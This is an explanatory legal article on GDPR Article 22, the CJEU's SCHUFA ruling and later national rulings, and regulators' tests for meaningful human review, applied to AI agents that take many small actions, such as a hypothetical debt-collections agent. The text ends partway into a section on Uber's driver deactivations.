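# Legal tests for meaningful human review, and how they apply to AI agents that make many small decisions

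## Automated decisions, human review and AI agents

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make decisions about people, as when a bank's system refuses a loan or a recruitment system turns down an applicant. Many laws treat such a decision differently if a person has really taken part in it. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and that no person has made. The UK and India have different data protection laws, and separate rules govern credit, work, health care and online platforms.

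The usual examples of automated decisions are single events, such as a system accepting or rejecting an application. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, with little human involvement in the steps between. Over some months it can take hundreds of small steps on one customer's account, none of which looks like a decision. This raises the question of how a law that protects people against decisions taken without a human applies to someone who loses money, work or a service through the combined effect of those steps. The general worry predates today's agents. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, warned that "many small decisions, taken together, can have large effects". His example was pricing software that leaves some groups in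 society consistently paying more.

### The elements of Article 22(1)

Article 22(1) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people a right against any decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if that decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as how reliably they will repay a debt.

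The rule applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a significant effect, meaning a legal effect or one of similar weight. (Zuiderveen Borgesius counts four conditions because he lists "solely" and "automated processing" separately, but this doesn't change the test.) A legal effect alters or settles someone's rights or duties, as Bygrave (2000) explained in *Minding the machine*, an article on the rule's predecessor. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a court judgment and a decision on a state pension as examples of decisions with legal effects, and a bank's automatic denial of credit as an example of one with an effect of similar weight.

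Article 22 applies only when all its elements are present. It does not cover a serious decision that an official makes with a computer's help, or a fully automated decision about something trivial. In both cases, the controller (the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed and is responsible for it) must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. Each element has led to disputes. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, for example, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score can itself be a decision when a different company acts on it.

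According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, most lawyers read the article as a prohibition in principle, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. They read it this way even though the article is worded as a right, which might suggest that it has no effect until someone invokes it.

The 2016 wording of Article 22 still stands, but it could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have reworked the article. By March 2026 that change appeared to have been dropped from a draft circulating among the member states, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of European digital rights groups. The member states announced their common position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In a report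 the next day, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White listed amendments on sensitive data, AI training and cookies, but none to Article 22, and noted that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position. Campaigners were still appealing to legislators in late November, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a statement signed by the French human rights league.

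### The 1995 rule and its disuse

Article 22 of the GDPR descends from Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. Bygrave traces the idea back to a French statute of 1978. That statute barred judges from basing an assessment of human conduct on any automatic processing that described a citizen's profile or personality. Government bodies and private organisations could use such processing, as long as they did not rely on it alone. The European rule applied this second, milder restriction to everyone.

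The European Commission gave two reasons for the provision while the Directive was in draft. In 1990 it argued that people would lose their influence over important decisions if institutions judged them only by their "data shadow", the picture of them in stored records. In 1992 it added that a computer's output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. Researchers now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

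The two reasons support slightly different rules. A person who loses influence to a fully automatic system has an obvious complaint under a test based on the word "solely". Automation bias, though, affects decisions where a human is present, which such a test tends not to cover. Zuiderveen Borgesius also finds that many of the risks of discrimination are similar whether a system decides alone or advises a person who decides.

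Article 15 was narrower than its successor in one respect, because it also required the processing to be "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. The Commission gave the example of a cash machine that refuses money to a customer who has gone over a credit limit, which fell outside the rule. The machine compares two figures without assessing the customer's character. The GDPR omits this condition and mentions profiling only as something that automated processing includes. On its face, then, Article 22 can apply to a decision that involves no judgement of personality, if the other conditions are met.

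Hardly anyone used the older provision. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it depended on several ambiguous conditions and collapsed if any one failed. Eighteen years later, Zuiderveen Borgesius called it a dead letter. Its design may not be the only reason it was so little used. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025; first published in 2019) attributes poor compliance with the whole Directive to its low fines. A rule that nobody enforces will look unworkable even if it isn't, so the record before 2018 is weak evidence about the test itself. The GDPR brought much larger fines but kept the structure in which one missing element defeats the claim.

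### Review before the decision and review after it

Human review does two jobs in this scheme, and they have opposite legal consequences.

Meaningful human involvement, meaning a person's real influence on a decision before it takes effect, puts the decision outside Article 22. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank employee who denies a loan on the recommendation of an AI system. The article does not apply unless the employee is rubber-stamping. Bygrave had read the 1995 text in much the same way, taking "solely" to describe a process in which no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome. Read strictly, the word would cover almost nothing, since people write the programs. A decision issued under an official's name is still solely automated if nobody has assessed the computer's result. The Commission's example from 1992 was an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely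 on the result of a computerised psychological test.

British legislation now includes the phrase "meaningful human involvement in the taking of a decision", according to *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision.

Human intervention on request means that a person reconsiders an automated decision after it has been made, at the request of the person affected. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must offer this, along with a chance for the person affected to state their view and contest the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses a loan on its website but lets the customer phone to have a human reconsider. The original refusal is still a solely automated decision, and offering human review is one of the conditions the bank must meet to make it.

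*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the Irish Data Protection Commission's guide for the public, uses "human intervention" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Processing counts as automated when it happens "without human intervention", and a few lines later "human intervention" is the safeguard that people may obtain afterwards. A lender's automatic refusals remain within Article 22 even if it has a good appeals desk. Its decisions fall outside Article 22 if a loan officer really weighs each application, and the applicant then has no claim to intervention under Article 22(3).

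A controller can therefore avoid the restrictions by putting a person into the process. Hoofnagle and colleagues see in the GDPR a "clear policy preference for human-in-the-loop systems", and this is one of the places where that preference affects companies in practice. Being able to avoid the restrictions this way also gives companies an incentive to supply a reviewer who does very little, which makes the definition of "meaningful" important.

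Timing does not always separate the two jobs clearly. The Commission suggested in 1992 that a lender whose scoring system produced a negative result could delay its final answer until staff had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. That study would come after the machine's output but before the decision, so it would count as involvement if it was genuine. The relevant moment is when the decision takes effect, which is usually easy to identify for a loan.

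### What an AI agent does

The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) identify agents by what they do. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and chooses their order. It uses outside software, such as databases, web browsers or payment systems. It carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, although some organisations require a person to confirm every action. It changes things in the world, for example by sending an email, making a payment or altering a record. It also checks the result and adjusts its plan, which may mean trying again, changing its approach or passing the matter to a human.

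The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives a similar account in its Tech Futures report on agentic AI. Most current agents combine tools and memory with a large language model, a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text. The ICO excludes chatbots that are not connected to outside tools, even if their sellers call them agents.

A customer service AI agent of the kind that Nannini and colleagues describe receives a complaint in ordinary language, searches the company's help pages, retrieves the customer's order history and writes a reply. It may then issue a refund, change the order, open a ticket or schedule a call-back. In recruitment, agents screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails. The ICO found companies already using agents for more advanced customer service tasks, such as checking several internal systems to see whether a complaint is valid,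 but listed refunds among the things agents could do in future. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues instead listed refunds among the ordinary work of deployed agents, though they did not measure how common each use is.

Each of these steps is an act, whether or not the law would call it a decision. Rejecting a candidate clearly looks like a decision, while sending a reminder or moving a call from Tuesday to Friday does not. But the acts are connected, because the agent chooses each one to pursue a goal, taking into account what the earlier ones achieved.

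Bygrave anticipated part of the difficulty in 2000, using the example of a web page that changed its advertisements according to a visitor's browsing history. He thought that such a change could be a decision, and one argument he gave was that the person responsible for programming the software was still a human decision-maker. In a footnote he allowed that "intelligent agents" might one day act so independently that it would be hard to connect their behaviour with any particular human, though he expected that the law could probably still identify one. That possibility is now closer. Conventional software follows a fixed path to a result, but an agent, as the ICO describes it, can devise its own and may take steps that nobody anticipated. Finding out afterwards why it took them can require an intensive search through its logs.

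Agents also make it harder to say what a court or regulator should test. The unit of assessment can be one act, a series of acts or the whole process. When a lender refuses a loan, the refusal is the obvious thing to examine. With an agent, the choice of unit may determine the outcome, because minor acts can add up to a serious effect (accumulation).

### The collections case

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses an AI agent to collect overdue payments. Over six months, the agent takes 60 actions on one borrower's account. It charges 15 late fees of €12 each, postpones a call-back nine times, sends 35 messages, and places the borrower on a 12-month payment plan that costs €20 a month more than the best plan available.

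| Type of act | Number of acts | Cost to the borrower |
|---|---:|---:|
| Late fee of €12 | 15 | €180 |
| Postponed call-back | 9 | no direct charge |
| Message | 35 | no direct charge |
| Payment plan costing €20 a month too much for 12 months | 1 | €240 |
| **Total** | **60** | **€420** |

The borrower is charged the €420 in separate fees and in monthly instalments of the plan's extra cost, so no bill shows the total. Some of the instalments are due after the six months have ended.

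## When a score or recommendation counts as a decision

An agent like the one in the collections case may also produce outputs that the borrower never sees, such as a note to staff that the account is a poor risk. An employee or another program then acts on the note. In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether such an output can itself be a decision under Article 22, or whether only the last step counts.

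### The refused loan

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, sells businesses predictions about consumers. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate, for example, how likely that person is to repay a loan. In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court called OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade-press report on a later stage of the litigation, OQ had applied for €5,000 from TeamBank's EasyCredit service in July 2018 and her score was 85.96%. TeamBank classed that score as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA's database contained no negative entries about her payments.

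OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions. According to CIPL (2024), an industry-backed policy centre, SCHUFA said it had performed only preparatory acts for the lender.

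Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions under Article 22. If SCHUFA had made no decision, it didn't owe OQ this information, and a lender generally can't provide it because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Hesse's data protection commissioner sided with SCHUFA in 2020, and OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is already a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, and the CJEU answered that it is.

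### The Court's reasoning

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU noted that Article 22(1) covers acts that have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree. Under recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the concept is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will meet future payments.

The Court dealt with the requirement of solely automated processing in one paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the calculation as automated. The Court applied the requirement to calculating the score and did not ask what the lender's staff had done with the application.

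It was less obvious that the score had a significant effect, because a score affects no one until somebody uses it. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence over the bank significantly affected the applicant. The Court held that producing a score is itself a decision where the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit, so whether the agency has made a decision depends on how the lender later uses the score.

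The Court then tested this reading against the purpose of Article 22 and found that treating the score as only a preparatory act would leave a "lacuna in legal protection". Companies could avoid the article by having one company calculate the score and another issue the refusal. Applicants would also lose their explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank could not.

The Court also confirmed the majority view that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, whether or not the person affected invokes it. Scoring that meets the test is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. The Court noted that the Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts that a German statute on the use of credit scores provided an exception, but left that question for them to decide.

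### What the Court took as given

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national courts, so it did not investigate how German banks use scores. The phrase "draws strongly" and the finding about "almost all cases" came from the Wiesbaden court. That factual finding makes the score a decision, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out. So the same score could be a decision when one client relies on it and mere information when another weighs it against other evidence. SCHUFA's clients include retailers, telecom companies, utilities and transport firms as well as financial institutions, as CIPL notes, and SCHUFA may not know how each of them uses a score. This makes it hard for an agency to work out its own duties. But an agency can ask its clients how they use its scores more easily than an applicant can.

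The English text uses two phrases that differ in strength. A bank could "draw strongly" on several sources at once, while a "determining role" suggests that the score settles the matter. The German text, which is in the language of the case, uses one adjective, *maßgeblich*, in both places. It means something close to "decisive", which favours the more demanding reading, though a decisive factor need not be the only one.

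Before the judgment, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, an independent adviser to the Court, proposed almost the same answer but added a condition. According to the press release on the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-634/21* (2023), the recipient had to draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice", a phrase that focuses on a lender's habits over many applications. The Court's answer omits this phrase, and national courts have since disagreed about whether to examine a lender's general practice or the single refusal.

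The Court also did not decide whether the lender's refusal was an automated decision, and mentioned that possibility only as an assumption. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, describes a 2025 decision by the Austrian data protection authority about an energy supplier that confirmed a consumer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later, with no human involved. The authority held that the credit agency KSV1870 had made one automated decision by supplying the decisive score, and that the supplier had made another by screening the application. The supplier could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no consent, so the authority prohibited it from calculating the consumer's scores for automated decisions unless the consumer agreed.

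### Hard cases for "draws strongly"

A score that matches 95% of a bank's decisions may resemble the "almost all cases" of the ruling, but the percentage alone is weak evidence that the bank relies on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If most of them also earn too little to repay, the bank might have refused 90 of them without seeing a score. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a law-firm blog post, the Wiesbaden court observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal even when the loan otherwise appeared worthwhile, which is evidence that the score influenced the decision.

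The ruling gives no clear answer when a bank refuses 60% of low-scoring applicants, since the Court set no threshold. Much depends on how those refusals are made. Staff at one bank might weigh every low-scoring application and refuse 60 out of 100, in which case it is hard to call the score decisive in general. Software at another bank might refuse 60 applicants outright and pass the other 40 to staff. The refusal rate could be the same at both banks, but nobody at the second has considered the 60 applicants at all. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on multi-stage profiling, call this selective automation: a process can have adequate human input overall while some people receive none. Article 22 protects individuals, so the 60 have a good argument that how carefully staff treated the other 40 is irrelevant to their claim, though the CJEU did not address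 the point.

The number of inputs is also a poor guide. A lender might award up to 20 points for each of five inputs, one of them a credit score. If the pass mark is 60, an applicant who gets zero for the credit score can still pass, because the other four inputs offer up to 80 points. If the pass mark is 85, the same zero guarantees rejection, even though the credit score is still only one of five inputs.

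OQ's case depended on a dispute like this when it returned to Wiesbaden. TeamBank said that the score was one factor among many, alongside income checks and existing debts. PPC Land reports that the court, in its judgment of 19 November 2025, held that the bank's reliance on the score was enough for Article 22 to apply, regardless of the other factors. TeamBank requested the score for every application and used it at several stages. The bank had also developed a special scoring model for its EasyCredit loans, and the court inferred that a score built for one product would carry substantial weight. The court permitted an appeal.

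A ranking can settle the outcome for people whose files nobody reads. Suppose software ranks 200 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The recruiter may consider those 20 carefully, but nobody decides to reject the other 180. Binns and Veale warn that automation early in a process can close off outcomes despite human input later. The SCHUFA ruling is hardly needed for the 180, because the ranking is the last step in their applications and recital 71 already gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. If the recruiter instead works through all the files in ranked order, the ranking matters legally only if the delay seriously affects an applicant, for instance because the recruiter fills the post before reaching their file.

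Two years before the SCHUFA ruling, Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find clear and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems. They asked where in a chain of steps the decision lies, and the CJEU has since ruled that it can lie in an early step that determines a later one. They also asked whether an effect must actually occur or need only be possible. The CJEU left that question open, and courts in Germany and Austria have had to deal with it since.

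### General reliance or proof in the individual case

German civil courts have divided over what a claimant must show. PayTechLaw describes the following rulings, all on claims against SCHUFA.

| Court | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | An abstract risk that scores determine decisions | Ban on automated scoring of the claimant |
| Munich Higher Regional Court, February 2025 | Specific proof that the score determined the individual decision | Claim failed |
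| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | Evidence that scores are clearly decisive, drawn from their commercial use and letters from banks | Ban and €1,000 in damages |
| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | No initial proof of decisive influence, because the court presumed it and SCHUFA failed to rebut it | €3,000 in damages for several violations |
| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court, June 2025 | Specific proof that the score determined the individual decision | Claim failed |

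The higher courts take the stricter view. They also point out that lending law requires banks to consider factors such as income and assets, which is a reason not to presume that the score determines the outcome. This argument is weaker for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, where lawyers disagree about how much else a lender must check. SCHUFA announced appeals against the three rulings it lost.

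The final Wiesbaden judgment is easier to reconcile with the higher courts than its result suggests, because OQ could identify a specific loan, the lender, and a statement from that lender about how it used the score. Many claimants have only a score and a general account of SCHUFA's importance.

Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has also required an actual decision. In June 2026 it ruled on a man's request for an explanation of a credit score that a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The company used scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could trigger an automatic refusal. A lower court had upheld an order to explain the score because scores were a decisive factor in how the company dealt with customers. The credit agency objected that it might merely have contributed to an automated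 decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the lower court's judgment, holding that someone had to establish that the company made a concrete decision about this man, that the score decisively influenced it, and that the decision seriously affected him.

This approach limits Article 22 to decisions, since otherwise every credit check might count as one. But the approach also reopens part of the gap that the CJEU wanted to close. People often ask for an explanation to find out whether a score harmed them, and here they are entitled to one only after the harmful decision has been identified. If the retailer kept no record of why it withdrew the option to pay by invoice, the customer and the credit agency may both be unable to establish the reason.

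### When a person has the last word

The same Austrian court had read SCHUFA broadly two weeks after the CJEU issued it. The case (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) concerned software that the public employment service, AMS, had developed to estimate people's chances of finding work. The software used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health impairments and caring duties, to sort job-seekers into groups with high, medium or low prospects. It did not account for motivation, addiction, debts or housing. An adviser was supposed to discuss the result with the job-seeker and then decide on a support plan.

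In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system starting in January 2021 unless AMS could show a suitable legal basis. A lower court lifted the ban, reasoning that the advisers made the final decision and that AMS had trained them not to accept the software's result without question.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed. The lender in SCHUFA also had the final say, so giving advisers the final say could not by itself prevent the software's output from being a decision. Training and guidelines might show that the groupings did not rest exclusively on the software, but the software could still have been decisive. The court sent the case back for findings on which other factors the advisers considered, and to what extent.

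This applied SCHUFA to a new setting. The CJEU had described the danger of circumvention in a case involving an applicant, an agency and a lender, whereas AMS both ran the software and employed the advisers. An organisation that does both holds the score, the method and the file, so the problem of a lender that cannot explain the score disappears. But the Austrian court was concerned about the remaining danger of circumvention, because such an organisation can still separate the machine's output from the human decision in form only.

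When the lower court reheard the case, it found no breach. *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, emphasises that the advisers kept full authority to decide. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that they could override the software. If the outcome rested on formal authority alone, it would be hard to reconcile with the 2023 judgment, which required evidence of how much the software influenced decisions in practice.

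The SCHUFA ruling does not explain how to distinguish reliance on a score from independent agreement with it. An adviser might study every file properly and still agree with the software almost every time because the software is usually right. Her review would be meaningful, but the software's output might still count as a separate automated decision because the outcome nearly always follows it.

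In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Francesca Palmiotto (2024) draws on systems that public authorities use in migration and asylum to argue that the legal concept of an automated decision fits badly with software that assists officials instead of replacing them. She proposes a taxonomy of automated systems that lawyers could use alongside the existing rules to identify which fundamental rights are at stake. They could then examine a risk flag or a ranking without first classifying it as a decision, but they would still have to show that it is one for Article 22 to apply.

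### Flags, summaries and rankings from an agent

None of these rulings concerned an AI agent, but their reasoning can apply to an agent's intermediate outputs. For example, the collections agent might mark a borrower as "unlikely to cooperate" before the lender considers whether to offer hardship relief, such as a pause in payments.

If software refuses relief to everyone with that mark, the refusal is an automated decision, and producing the mark may be another. If the lender runs both steps, treating the mark as a separate decision adds fairly little, since the lender already has to explain the refusal. It matters more if an outside company acts as a controller and supplies such marks to many lenders. That company would be in much the same position as KSV1870 and would have no contract with the borrower to rely on.

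If an employee decides on relief, the lender needs evidence of how much the mark affects the decision. Suppose staff refuse 57 of 60 marked borrowers, but only 12 of 60 unmarked borrowers with similar incomes and arrears. The difference suggests that the mark largely determines the outcome, whatever is in the staff manual. If staff instead refuse 15 of the 60 marked borrowers, the mark would be hard to call decisive. A lender can't make this comparison unless it records which accounts had the mark.

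A summary is harder to test because it may recommend nothing, and it has no low score that could lead to refusal in almost all cases. The agent could condense six months of messages into a paragraph and leave out that the borrower had reported a stay in hospital. The employee would be free to decide either way but would be relying on an incomplete account. The lender could measure the summary's influence by giving staff the full file in a sample of cases and seeing how often they reach a different result. The CJEU's concept of a decision is broad enough that such a summary might count as one, but its ruling concerned a probability value, and no court discussed here has treated a summary as a decision.

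Whether a ranking counts as a decision depends on what happens to the people at the bottom. An agent that orders call-backs by expected repayment may keep moving the same borrower down the list. This probably has little effect if staff reach everyone within a few days. But if the borrower never reaches anyone who can grant relief, the ranking amounts in practice to a refusal, even though no one recorded one.

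In all these examples, the early output matters because it leads to a later outcome that is serious in itself, as SCHUFA's score led to a refused loan. Much of what the collections agent does leads to no such outcome. The mark might make the agent slightly more likely to charge a €12 fee, send another message or postpone a call, without determining whether it does. Even when the mark does determine a fee, the fee is small, so it gives the mark little legal weight unless the law counts the fees together.

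## What a person must do for human involvement to count

An employee with the final say over a machine's output may do nothing except click "confirm". The GDPR does not define how much human involvement is enough, so lawyers rely on a few court rulings and on guidance from data protection authorities. The main guidance on automated decisions is WP251, which Europe's authorities adopted in its final form in February 2018. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, quotes the central passage in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*: a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

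Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The statute does not define "meaningful", but the regulator, the ICO, interprets it in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March.

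The most detailed account is *Meaningful Human Intervention*, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published for consultation in March 2025. The authority uses "intervention" where British law uses "involvement", and also uses "intervention" for a review after the decision.

### Authority and competence

The person must be able to change the result. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer and a prisoner's application for parole. The file includes a software prediction of how likely the prisoner is to reoffend, and a judge makes the decision. The officer's involvement doesn't count, because the officer can't change the prediction or the decision and only carries the decision out.

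Formal power to override a system is not enough if staff can't use it. In an example from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the alert is linked to the wrong employee, but nobody has ever explained how to correct the system. Spain's AEPD also mentions employers that limit how many outputs staff may dispute, or that make disputing them burdensome. Polish job centres gave their staff a handbook warning that the system recorded every change. According to the Dutch authority, staff there rarely went against the software because they feared punishment. A manual that says staff can override a system is therefore weak evidence that they can do so in practice.

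A competent reviewer understands both the subject of the decision and the software. The AEPD expects a health professional in the relevant specialty to review an automated diagnosis. The ICO wants reviewers to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The Dutch authority asks only for a general understanding of how the software reaches its results, and suggests using a team if nobody has both kinds of knowledge.

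This requirement is hard to meet for machine-learning systems, whose results even specialists may struggle to explain. But human involvement can still be meaningful in such cases. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation argued otherwise, according to the summary in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), but a loan officer who can't make sense of a credit score can ignore it and assess the applicant's income, debts and payment history herself. Her decision would then be a human one. However, this takes most of the time that the lender bought the score to save, so the lender has a strong incentive to let her accept the score instead.

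The British duty to consider profiling deals with the same problem. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to fully explain or challenge the outcome. The duty sets no threshold, and a person can be meaningfully involved in a decision that relies heavily on profiling, but this is harder to achieve. A manager can check a count of late arrivals against the clock records in a few minutes, but to check a prediction that a borrower is "unlikely to cooperate", an employee has to know what data went into it and how often such predictions are wrong.

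### The relevant data and the time to consider them

The authorities describe the relevant data differently. The ICO refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", which a company could take to mean the software's own inputs. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the relevant data can include more, such as information from the affected person. It warns that the decision may still be solely automated if the reviewer has no room to judge whether other facts matter.

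The Dutch authority gives two examples of mistakes that a human reviewer might catch. Fraud-detection software may flag an exceptionally large amount caused by a misplaced comma. It may also draw the wrong conclusion when someone's address field is empty because their address is protected. The reviewer could recognise the comma as a typing error from the record the software used, but might have to contact the person to find out why the address is missing.

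The broader reading fits WP251 better. In its example of a decision that is not solely automated, a person reviews a recommendation and also takes "other factors" into account. On the broader reading, an employee who relied only on the collections agent's summary, which left out the hospital stay, would not have considered all the relevant data.

Reviewers need the freedom to look further when something seems wrong, but they don't have to investigate everyone. The Dutch authority points out that a request for more information can itself burden the person who receives it, and that data protection law limits how much an organisation may collect.

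The reviewer also needs enough time. The AEPD imagines an employee who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would require a pace of about 21 pages a minute, with no time for other work. The Dutch authority sets no minimum because the time needed depends on the context, and it accepts that a decision with milder consequences may need less.

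The Dutch authority applied these criteria in August 2025, when it wrote to the Dutch tax administration about more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for extra attention. According to the annex to that letter, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the tax administration reported that people intervened for more than three-quarters of the tools. There was no human intervention for almost 15%, and for a few it was unknown. The authority did not accept the first figure as proof of meaningful involvement. It told the tax administration to examine whether a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determined the consequences for the taxpayer. It added that time pressure or a confusing system could make a decision solely automated even if an employee was involved.

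Not every tool needs a reviewer, because some selections have no serious consequences. But where the tax administration (Belastingdienst) relies on human involvement, it has to be able to demonstrate that involvement. In its response, it listed among the authority's concerns that meaningful intervention was sometimes absent or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to show it.

### Before the decision takes effect

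The ICO is the most explicit about timing. A person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to someone, while it can still change the decision. If the collections agent charges a €12 late fee overnight and an employee looks at the charge on Friday, the review comes too late to count, even if the employee refunds the fee. The Dutch authority made the same point when it told the tax administration that offering human intervention after the decision could not justify its use of profiling.

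Some decisions take effect too quickly for a later review to help. The AEPD gives the examples of a person trying to board a flight or enter an event. If software refuses a passenger at the gate, an employee who reviews the case an hour later can't put her on the plane. An organisation that wants human involvement here needs someone at the gate with the power to let her through.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers human involvement less meaningful if the person only checks a finished result, because the decision has essentially already been made. This is especially so if nobody knows how the software reached the result. The authority contrasts software that labels a pupil a "slacker" with software that gives a teacher several pieces of information from which to draw a conclusion. Some respondents to the consultation wanted to stop algorithms from presenting reviewers with a final decision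 at all. The authority's consultation document did not go that far, since a thorough human analysis at the end can still be meaningful.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidelines on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidelines still require reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

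### The ICO's rule on spot checks

The ICO's draft lists five criteria for meaningful involvement and describes them as non-exhaustive. A person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system;
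- take into account the relevant data and factors.

These criteria largely follow WP251. The more demanding part of the ICO's guidance is that the person should apply them "every time they make a decision about a person". Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions will have no meaningful human involvement.

Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loan applications in a month, and staff carefully examine 50 of them before the letters go out. Those 50 applicants may have received a human decision, but the other 950 have not, even if staff found no mistakes in the sample. The sample is good evidence that the software works well, but the test under Article 22A is whether a person took part in the decision about a particular applicant.

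The ICO's reason applies to carefully designed samples as well as "ad hoc" ones, since any sample leaves some decisions unchecked. It also applies to selective automation, where software sends only the doubtful cases to staff. Spot checks can still reveal faults in the software. British law now permits most solely automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, so the 950 refusals may be lawful, but the lender can't treat them as human decisions.

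The draft excludes some other kinds of participation. Designing or building the system doesn't count because it happens long before any decision about a particular person, though the ICO treats some simple rules that people set in advance as human decisions. Entering data for the system to process doesn't count either. A review also doesn't count if it happens only when the customer challenges the result, as in the ICO's example of a bank whose software decides whether to offer higher credit limits. Organisations should record how a person took part in each decision.

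All this could still change. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and ADM as "forthcoming", so the spot-check rule was then only a proposal.

A strict final version would affect many organisations. The ICO mentions evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful involvement in its draft impact assessment of May 2026. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO also found that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

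### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered token review in a judgment of 4 April 2023 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796). Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after concluding that the drivers had committed fraud. They could no longer work through the app and lost a significant amount of income, according to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*. The drivers asked Uber for information about their personal data. Their right to an explanation of the system's logic depended on whether the deactivations were solely automated.

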